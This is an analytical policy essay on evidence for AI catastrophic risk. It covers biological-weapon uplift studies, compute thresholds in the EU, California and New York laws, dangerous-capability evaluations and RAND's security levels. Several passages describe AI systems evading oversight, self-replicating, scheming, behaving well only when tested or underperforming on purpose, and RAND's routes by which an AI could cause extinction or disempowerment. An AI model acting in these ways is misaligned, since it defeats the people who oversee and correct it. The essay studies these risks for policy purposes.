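Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to serve as the basis for an attack. Mouton and his colleagues concluded that helping to plan a biological attack was beyond existing models. Some of the models' answers were troubling, but these mostly repeated what was already on the internet.

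This was a much better test than asking a chatbot an alarming question and publishing the reply, because it had a comparison group, but it was very small. The published figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus one point, so the result is compatible with access to a model making plans noticeably worse or up to about 0.8 points better. The authors thought that differences between the teams mattered more than access to a model, and recommended that future studies use more teams and more models.

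Three extra teams illustrate the problem. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and even with a model's help they produced the worst and third-worst of the fifteen plans. The third was skilled at jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering questions that its developer has trained it to refuse. This team got the highest score, but fewer experts judged its plan, and they did so without the meeting that had lowered other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. After reading the chat logs and talking to the team, the authors attributed its success in biology to diligent reading of the scientific literature.

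The result is also harder to interpret because LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. Its poor performance was partly due to working safeguards, so officials can learn less from it about what the model could do without them. Developers who publish their model weights can't stop users from removing the safeguards.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to how RAND publicised the study. The announcement said that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a nonstate actor, although the teams had only written plans and had not tried any laboratory work. A model that doesn't help with planning might still help someone whose experiment keeps failing, or the other way round.

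The authors were more careful in the report itself. They wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful and that they expected the technology to change. They also gave a reason for doubting that planning is the main obstacle. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over fifty years, only 36 used a biological weapon, and more than half of those killed nobody. This suggests that biological attacks are hard, but a record of small failures is weak evidence about the rare success that worries biosecurity experts.

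### Was the Senate claim right?

For about a year after the RAND study, most published reviews agreed with it. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reached a similar conclusion that December when it compared the models then available to the public with internet access alone. It added that an attacker needs more than information.

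The official view had begun to change by January 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), general-purpose models had become substantially better at tests of biological weapons expertise since May 2024, and large-scale risks from near-future models were becoming "increasingly hard to rule out". The real-world effect remained unclear, partly because governments and companies keep key evidence secret and many relevant experiments are forbidden. In May 2025, Anthropic placed stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. In June, OpenAI said it expected that its next generation of models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

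RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) then went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments had relied on a mistaken idea of what makes biological weapons hard to develop. Many assessors put great weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and can't easily write down. Brent and McKelvey countered with the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist who had taught himself the complicated chemistry needed to make explosives, and also looked at past attempts to document how scientists produce viruses. They reasoned that if people can put most of the necessary steps into words, a language model can pass them on.

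To test this, they talked with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They treat one laboratory task as a stand-in for making other dangerous viruses, and report that the models gave accurate guidance on it. They conclude that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The two RAND publications concern different models and different tasks, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Mouton's teams used models from 2023 to plan an attack. Brent and McKelvey asked models from 2024 about laboratory work and judged the answers themselves. Their method is good at showing that a model can provide dangerous information, but weaker at showing how much further a novice would get with the model than with a textbook. Mouton and his colleagues had tried to measure that difference for planning. A fair test of Brent and McKelvey's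 claim would need novices to do harmless work in a real laboratory.

Newer systems can also operate scientific software by themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested for RAND whether seven AI agents could choose and run specialised biology programs. The agents could manage the initial steps, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Lee and colleagues did not claim that the agents could design a weapon, and recommended testing for that ability specifically. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development. According to Axios, the company also said it was keeping protein design and some other biological research abilities out of the generally available version of its most capable model. A company that withholds a useful feature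 from paying customers gives up revenue, which makes its concern more believable, although AI companies may also benefit from making their products sound powerful.

Alstott's claim about existing models was premature. It was trivially true if "assist" meant the kind of help an attacker could also get from a search engine. He offered senators no evidence that the models gave enough help to justify new regulation, and the best experiment on models of that period found no benefit, though it was too small and too narrow to prove him wrong. His forecast that more advanced systems would keep lowering the barriers unless they had safeguards has held up much better. Senators who acted on his testimony would have been relying on a reasonable prediction that he had presented as a present fact.

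### Policy papers that cited each other

Other think tanks made similar claims in 2023. GovAI's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued that the weights of some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and gave biological weapons as one of its main reasons. In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) checked the evidence for this concern by following every citation on the subject they could find.

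The post sets two conditions for good evidence. A language model must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and lacking it must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn illustrates the second condition with nuclear weapons, where the hard part is obtaining refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

1a3orn found almost no evidence that met this standard, and concluded that the many citations provided "an illusion of evidence". Some of the cited works were background papers about chemistry software. One citation was to OpenAI's account of how GPT-4 had re-engineered certain compounds, but those compounds were already publicly available online. Anthropic had reported that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models and found a small but growing risk, but it published neither the data nor a comparison with internet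 searches. The remaining evidence came from a single experiment with no control group.

Several people who worked on these papers replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. The GovAI paper had stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. It wanted developers to assess each model and be willing to keep the weights private if the dangers outweighed the benefits. One co-author nevertheless accepted that the post made valid criticisms of the biological literature and of how strongly the paper had put its case. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between present and future models, but complained that the paper's factual claims concerned models that might be far off, while its recommendations concerned what governments should do soon.

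Policy memos often describe a hypothetical AI ability as already present, or cite somebody who does, and Alstott's testimony has a version of this weakness. A conceptual report can stop at the claim that a model would be dangerous if it had the ability. Memo writers are tempted to go further because they have to explain why an official should act this year.

An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose papers 1a3orn had criticised, raised the different objection that people in this field often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to recreate an old pandemic virus. 1a3orn agreed that this was a real difficulty, but thought that organisations asking for laws based on secret information should meet a higher standard in everything they do publish. These organisations could also pay informed critics to work with them. That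 seems right, because outsiders have no other way to judge whether the secret evidence is sound.

The post covers only one paper, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. Some commenters who found the biological literature weak still thought 1a3orn had exaggerated. RAND's red-team study, published the following January, included the internet-only comparison that 1a3orn had found missing, and its result was awkward for people who wanted regulation.

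### How much evidence should a law need?

The argument over biological weapons became part of a wider dispute about evidence-based AI policy. Many researchers want officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. This focus is useful because it excludes help that attackers could easily get elsewhere and shows where a policy would do the most good. If obtaining materials is the hardest step, for instance, screening suppliers would protect people whether or not the attackers use AI.

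Waiting for better evidence is also a choice. Companies go on releasing models in the meantime, and nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have copied them. A demand for more research can also be a way to delay regulation, and the tobacco industry spent years using inconclusive studies for that purpose. For biological weapons, the most convincing experiment would be a crime. Convincing evidence of the danger from misalignment is even harder to get. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down. If officials wait for a conclusive demonstration of those abilities together, it may come too late for them to act on it.

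People on both sides can agree on rules that produce evidence. Governments can require companies to test models before release and publish the results, and can protect independent researchers from legal threats when they look for dangerous flaws. The reporting duty in Biden's order was partly a rule of this kind. It was a small burden compared with a ban, and a government could drop it if the reports were reassuring.

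A ban on publishing powerful models would need stronger evidence, since it would also take useful tools away from scientists and small companies. Some of 1a3orn's critics suggested temporary restrictions while testing improved. 1a3orn doubted that the restrictions would stay temporary, because regulators dislike risk and several campaign groups wanted them tightened over time. An expiry date in the law would partly address this worry, though legislators could renew the restrictions.

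### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which addressed the question its witnesses had avoided, whether AI could cause human extinction. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer, who says he worries more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI, proposed the report and led its three-person team. He explained the method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Forecasters had put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, and the team doubted that such numbers helped anyone make policy.

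The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The hypothesis was based on humans being too numerous, adaptable and widely spread to wipe out. The team assumed that an AI system would try to kill everyone, and examined whether it could succeed by any of three routes.

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way to extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
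- **Engineered pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI system would have to combine pathogens and then reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether this was likely, but could not rule it out.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change would not be enough. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a sufficiently large secret release could make the Earth uninhabitable.

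The third route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes RAND's researchers calling it "a true extinction threat" but admitting that AI's contribution was unclear. They also noted that an attacker might combine the methods.

To cause extinction by any of the three routes, an AI system would need four things: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He still rejected a halt to AI development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. Although RAND had addressed the extinction question directly, most of his recommendations were tasks for existing agencies and treaties: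 reducing nuclear weapons, limiting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, and improving pandemic surveillance. He also recommended research on AI safety.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory argued that the team had tested the wrong thing, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with about 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. The group said an AI system that gained control of a society in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. It also asked why a system far more intelligent than its opponents would limit itself to three methods that RAND had thought of.

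The Dutch example shows that control can require few deaths, but the German army had already invaded, and the example doesn't show that an AI system could gain that kind of power. One commenter also defended RAND for choosing a narrow question and answering it. The criticism still matters if the report is used as a reply to Carlsmith, because his fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone, which could happen with most people still alive. RAND made the question precise enough to investigate by leaving out disempowerment, the part that most worried him. His argument also requires only a machine that finds power useful for some other aim, not one that aims at extinction.

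RAND took up that part two months later. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with general-purpose systems that act autonomously and that human oversight fails to contain. It treats such an event as an emergency for which governments and companies should prepare a response.

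## Using computing power as the legal trigger

Once a proposal is aimed at a particular danger, somebody has to decide which companies must act on it. Carlsmith identifies dangerous systems by their abilities, but an official must be able to tell a company whether the law covers a model before training starts, when there is no model to test. Waiting until the model can be tested would be too late for some duties, such as protecting it from theft during training.

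Regulators in other fields often decide which companies a rule covers by counting something simple. The European Union puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there, although smaller platforms can also do harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. For AI, governments settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

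### How operations came to stand for danger

GovAI researchers did much to turn this into a policy. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, came out in July 2023, two months before Alstott testified. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in new models, which is a reason to regulate the most advanced models before anyone has shown they are dangerous. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to quantify than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are also physical, so a government can find them and a seller can refuse to supply them, which is much harder with data or algorithms.

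*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the most detailed defence of thresholds. It connects training compute to danger in three steps. First, researchers have observed that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its developer uses more compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. Second, models that make fewer errors tend to do better at useful tasks. Third, more capable models can do more harm, through misuse or by pursuing aims of their own, and more people come to depend on them.

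Heim and Koessler admit that each step from training compute to risk is only approximate. Some abilities seem to improve suddenly as models grow, and larger models have done worse on some tasks. Risk also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk".

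Think tanks still prefer computing power to the alternatives, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and already has to plan such an expensive run carefully. A cloud company can check how much computing power a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Small firms are mostly exempt because they can't afford runs this large. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments. The measure is also fairly hard to cheat, because a developer that cuts the number of operations and changes nothing else will get a worse model. A test score is easier to manipulate, since a developer could make a model do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful.

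Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve only as an "initial filter" for choosing which models companies and officials should examine more closely. They think a company whose model crosses the threshold should notify the government and test the model, and the test results should determine most of the safeguards. If the tests are reassuring, the company should be able to drop any precautions it took because of the threshold. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute, because a biased hiring program or a model that leaks private information can harm people however little compute went into it.

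Alstott barely explained the choice of 10^26 in his testimony. Heim and Koessler published this defence after that figure was already in the executive order and the EU had settled on 10^25. They judged both governments' use of thresholds to be largely in line with their advice.

### The arithmetic

For a language model, a standard rule of thumb gives the training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

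A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or about 10^26.

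The research group Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. As that model has 405 billion parameters, the formula implies about 16 trillion training tokens. The operation count is well over the European threshold and well under the American one. The American threshold is ten times the European one, but according to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold every year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in only about 20 months.

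A cluster at the executive order's separate reporting limit of 10^20 operations per second would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full use. Real clusters don't run at their theoretical maximum for days on end. At 40 per cent of that maximum, the run would take about 29 days.

This limit is harder to compare with RAND's proposal, because Alstott suggested that owners report clusters of more than 10,000 "advanced AI chips" but didn't name a chip. The comparison also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, because chips work faster with fewer bits. The table uses two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the older A100, and assumes full use.

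| Chip and precision | Operations per second, one chip | Chips needed to reach the order's limit | Time for 10,000 chips to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | About 320,000 | 371 days |
| H100, 16-bit | About 10^15 | About 100,000 | 116 days |
| H100, 8-bit | About 2 × 10^15 | About 50,000 | 58 days |

The order's limit was the looser one under any of these assumptions. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, refers to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" capacity but doesn't specify precision. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would be over the limit at 8-bit speed and under it at 16-bit speed. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favours the faster figure, but a company's lawyers might have argued for the slower one. Even at the slower speed, the cluster could train a model using 10^26 operations in 19 days. If the cluster had gone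 unreported, its owner would still have had to report the model, but the government would have lost the earlier warning that comes from knowing where the hardware is.

### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the most thorough case against using computing power as a legal trigger. When she wrote it, Sara Hooker ran the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere based a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay. The company has an interest in how governments regulate models, but readers can check most of her arguments for themselves.

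Hooker points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler's paper more or less confirms this. It describes the American threshold as just above the most advanced models of the time and the European threshold as low enough to include models already at the frontier. Both thresholds reflect how far the industry had got by 2023, not a point at which anyone had found that danger begins. Hooker doubts that anyone could find such a point, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale.

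She also argues that a model's size has become a bad guide to its ability. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 per cent to 77 per cent over about two years. These examples are weaker than they seem, because parameters are only one of the two quantities in the formula, and a small model trained on a vast amount of text can use more operations than a large one trained on little. Many of the examples also compare new models with old ones, so they show that methods improved, which Heim and Koessler accept.

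Epoch AI's work is a better test of whether compute tracks ability. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch estimated it for some models by comparing their exam scores with those of models whose compute was known. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is quite accurate for a quantity that varies by factors of hundreds, and it suggests that compute and ability rise together among models of roughly the same generation. But the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored as if it had been trained with almost five times as much compute as it really was, so a skilled team can evidently do much better than the trend predicts.

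Several of Hooker's other objections concern how to count compute. Some models contain many specialised parts and send each query to only a few of them, and the rules didn't specify whether to count the training of every part. They also didn't cover products that pass a question through several models in turn, each below the threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that when compute grows fourfold every year, the exact method hardly matters. This is a good answer for a regulator who wants to catch the leading models, but it doesn't help a company just below the threshold that needs to know whether it is breaking the law.

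The order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, had the least support from researchers on either side, although it addressed the danger Alstott had stressed most to senators. Hooker notes that one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether thresholds make sense in biology, where the quality of the data matters more and far more groups can afford the computing power.

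Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a certain top percentage of each year's models. The proposal would also combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold would keep the rule up to date, but a company could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its competitors released. The rule would also cover some models even in a year when every new model was harmless.

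### Getting the same abilities with fewer operations

Better algorithms let developers match an older model's abilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss models it would once have caught. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress, not evasion, but the effect is the same for a regulator worried about a specific ability. They acknowledge that it is a reason to lower the threshold over time. There are also reasons to raise it. The computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold catches smaller and smaller companies, and experience may show that the models just above it are harmless. Heim and Koessler can't say in advance which way a threshold should move.

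Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds make the problem worse by giving developers another incentive to use less compute. The extra incentive is probably small for most of them, because a company that can save tens of millions of dollars on a training run already has a strong reason to use less.

Distillation is a more deliberate way to save operations. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its answers to train a smaller "student", which may be nearly as capable. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could fall below the EU's threshold this way, but says this probably would not work, because the EU can also classify a model by its abilities. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act also counts the operations a developer spends on generating artificial training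 data. The problem is harder when a company learns from a competitor's model, because the competitor trained the teacher. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, raises a similar problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the operations of the original training.

Developers can also use computing power after training, by having a model reason at length before it answers or produce many answers and pick the best. None of this adds to the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Biden's order with Britain's emerging approach and finds that none of them accounts for such use. In Ansari's illustration, a developer might exploit this loophole by training a model with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26 and making up the difference in performance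 through repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Hooker cites estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth five to twenty times the original compute.

Heim and Koessler give the same range and suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. They doubted that such techniques would let a model overtake several generations of larger ones, partly because larger models also benefit from them. But they were writing in 2024, before reasoning models became common. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores, because those models use so much extra computing power when they answer. The whole argument depends on the connection between training compute and ability, which is clearly weaker for such models.

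The best reply from defenders of compute thresholds is that a first filter only has to catch the models that might do something new and dangerous, not measure their risk accurately. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Epoch judges that even o1 and o3 probably started from models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

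This reply works much better for unknown dangers than for known ones. If officials want early warning of abilities nobody has seen before, they should watch the largest training runs. But if they fear a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a virus, the hundredth model to acquire it may be as dangerous as the first and may take far fewer operations to train. California's legislators recognised this in the findings at the start of their AI law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), where they wrote that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further laws.

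### The thresholds in law

Biden's threshold disappeared with his order in January 2025, but 10^26 survived in state law.

| Law | Threshold | What else matters | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | A developer can argue that its model is safe enough to exempt. The European Commission can add models below the line | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
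| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations in the original act. The amended version also uses computing power | The same revenue figure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's version is closest to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose "systemic risk", and evidence about the model can overturn the presumption. The classification has carried more serious consequences since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

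California's threshold has no such exceptions. Instead, from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler claimed both as advantages of training compute, so any replacement would have to do well on criteria that favour compute. California also departed from their advice by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. They had wanted to leave these out because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent more compute and developers repeat it many times. California's choice looks wiser now that reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, have become more common.

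New York first defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and used the cost of that computing power to decide which developers to cover, according to FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the governor and legislators agreed to replace the cost test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The amended act, which the governor signed in March 2026, closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both states therefore use computing power as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, and revenue as a proxy for whether its developer can afford the paperwork. A company below the revenue threshold has lighter duties even if its model is very large and dangerous.

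The number of models above each threshold has grown quickly. In July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially passed 10^25 operations, and perhaps a handful of others had passed it too. None had officially passed 10^26. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. It estimated that two of the 33 were above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both counts are now too low, because developers have released many large models since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. A separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), projects 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Unless governments raise the thresholds, rules designed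 for a few exceptional models will soon cover a large part of the industry.

These counts also show that training compute is easy to measure mainly for the developer. Epoch rated only nine of its 33 estimates as highly precise. A cloud company could check a customer's figure, as Heim and Koessler suggest, but some of the largest developers, such as Google, run their own data centres and have no outside supplier that could check theirs.

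### What the number kept of the original worry

A compute threshold applies whether the worry is terrorists or the models' own aims, while an identity check on customers addresses only the first. Biden's order reflected both worries in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which lists three examples of dangerous abilities. The first two concern weapons and cyberattacks, and the third is evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is much closer to Carlsmith's analysis than anything in Alstott's testimony is. While the interim threshold applied, officials could demand reports on a model without first proving that it had any of these abilities.

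A computing threshold leaves out most of Carlsmith's argument. An operation count doesn't directly measure whether a system can plan or has the wrong aims. Hooker points out that a model with safety training and one without it can have the same count. The threshold therefore can't show whether developers have made a system safe, which is the problem in Carlsmith's third premise. It covers only his concern with very capable systems and leaves the rest to the tests that follow.

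Trump's June 2026 order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), uses a model's measured ability as the trigger. Officials are to develop a classified test of AI models' skill at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". This avoids many of Hooker's objections, because an efficient model can be covered even if it was trained with fewer operations. But the test covers only one danger, so a model that was excellent at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Developers also can't tell from their own records before training whether a model will be covered, as they can with a compute threshold. And if a model had aims of its own, it might have a reason to do badly on the test, whereas it couldn't change the number of operations used to train it.

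## Turning loss-of-control scenarios into tests, security levels and law

Officials can use an operation count to choose which models to examine, but not to decide what to look for in them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models for the abilities that a catastrophe would require. Most of its 21 authors worked for AI companies, but Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung came from GovAI, and Jess Whittlestone from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, had by then moved to Google DeepMind. Unlike the two RAND witnesses, Shevlane and colleagues cite Carlsmith's report, using it for one of their examples of an extreme outcome, the "widespread disempowerment" of governments and the public.

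### From a scenario to a list of abilities

The paper lists nine dangerous abilities. Some, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to build weapons, would be as useful to a human criminal as to a misaligned AI system. Others are closer to Carlsmith's first premise, which concerns systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them. The list includes planning over long periods, deceiving people, and "situational awareness", which covers a model's ability to tell training, testing and real use apart. It also includes self-proliferation, in which a model leaves its developer's computers and runs copies of itself elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for this last ability before their wider release.

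A tester can set tasks for each ability and score the results. But Carlsmith worried about what a system would do with its abilities, so Shevlane and colleagues also proposed alignment evaluations. These would check for signs that a model pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power or resists being shut down. The researchers expected such tests to be the hardest to build. For example, a chatbot may say that it doesn't mind being shut down, but this reveals little about what it would do if it could actually prevent the shutdown.

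They connected the two kinds of test with a rule. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. The developer would then need very strong evidence from alignment evaluations before releasing it. The ability test came first because it didn't require anyone to know the model's aims.

The paper also recommended that governments require outside audits of highly capable models and make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. It suggested that in a more mature system, a risky training run might need a regulator's approval.

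### The clause on evading human control

Five months later, President Biden's executive order included evading control in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition, published in the Federal Register, covers models that perform well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. One example, in Section 3(k)(iii), is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

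The clause doesn't mention a model's aims, so a model that is good at deceiving people could meet the definition even if it deceived them only on request. The clause also doesn't specify who does the evading. In Carlsmith's argument, the AI system escapes its overseers, but a lawyer could just as well apply the clause to a smuggler who uses a chatbot to fool customs inspectors, which would make it another rule about misuse.

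Self-replication, on which developers had to report any test results, is also a capability rather than a tendency. The order came closest to covering tendencies in its definition of red-teaming, which includes the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". A developer that found its model seeking power during such a test could have reported it under that heading, but the order didn't require developers to test for it.

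The drafters followed the paper's cautious logic in one respect. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. Otherwise a company could have avoided the definition by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

The resemblance between the paper and the clause is too general to show that the drafters used the paper, and the public texts don't identify who suggested the clause.

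### What a test of ability can show

The case for relying on ability tests is that a model needs certain abilities to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. If it can't plan beyond a few steps or keep a lie consistent, its goals matter much less, and officials can leave it alone without settling whether machines have goals at all. The tests also cover both loss of control and criminal misuse, since a model that can't attack a computer network can't help a criminal attack one either.

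This reasoning gets weaker as models improve. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, cites experiments in which 11 of 32 AI systems were able to replicate themselves. If a third of the systems in a study have an ability, that ability alone can't identify the dangerous ones. Many of the abilities on the 2023 list are also useful. Customers will pay for a model that plans well over long periods, so developers have a strong reason to build one, and a ban on such models would cover much of the industry's best work.

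Once a model has the abilities, only evidence about its behaviour can answer Carlsmith's original question. Such evidence is unreliable in both directions. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model which knows it is being tested might behave well on purpose, and that people might trust good results too much. They also feared that developers who keep discarding models that fail might gradually select training methods that produce models good at appearing safe.

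A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, point out that evaluations of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, may demonstrate behaviour that doesn't occur in real use. Their organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, therefore collects public reports of incidents outside the laboratory in its Loss of Control Observatory. In July 2026 the observatory recorded more than 300 cases in which AI systems lied, ignored instructions or escaped their users' control, nearly twice June's figure. These numbers come from the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident database. The increase doesn't by itself show that models were getting worse, because reports would also rise if more people used AI agents or paid attention to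 their mistakes.

An ability test addresses the original worry only as the first half of the procedure that the 2023 paper described. It works well for clearing weak models. When a model is strong, the test shows that the developer needs further evidence, which the executive order didn't require.

### RAND's security levels

Some of the proposed protections don't depend on knowing what a model wants. In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, including Alstott. They described 38 ways of stealing a model's weights and defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should be able to stop:

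1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for an easy target.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The routine operations of the most capable state hacking organisations.
5. Those organisations' top-priority operations.

The scale gave companies and officials a common vocabulary. Before that, a company could promise "strong security" without specifying whether it meant protection against an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. Google DeepMind used the scale in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, which recommended roughly level 2 for models that could significantly help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

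The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced models, also draws on RAND's work. Developers that follow its safety chapter must explain how far their security measures match relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's report. The chapter doesn't require them to meet any particular RAND security level.

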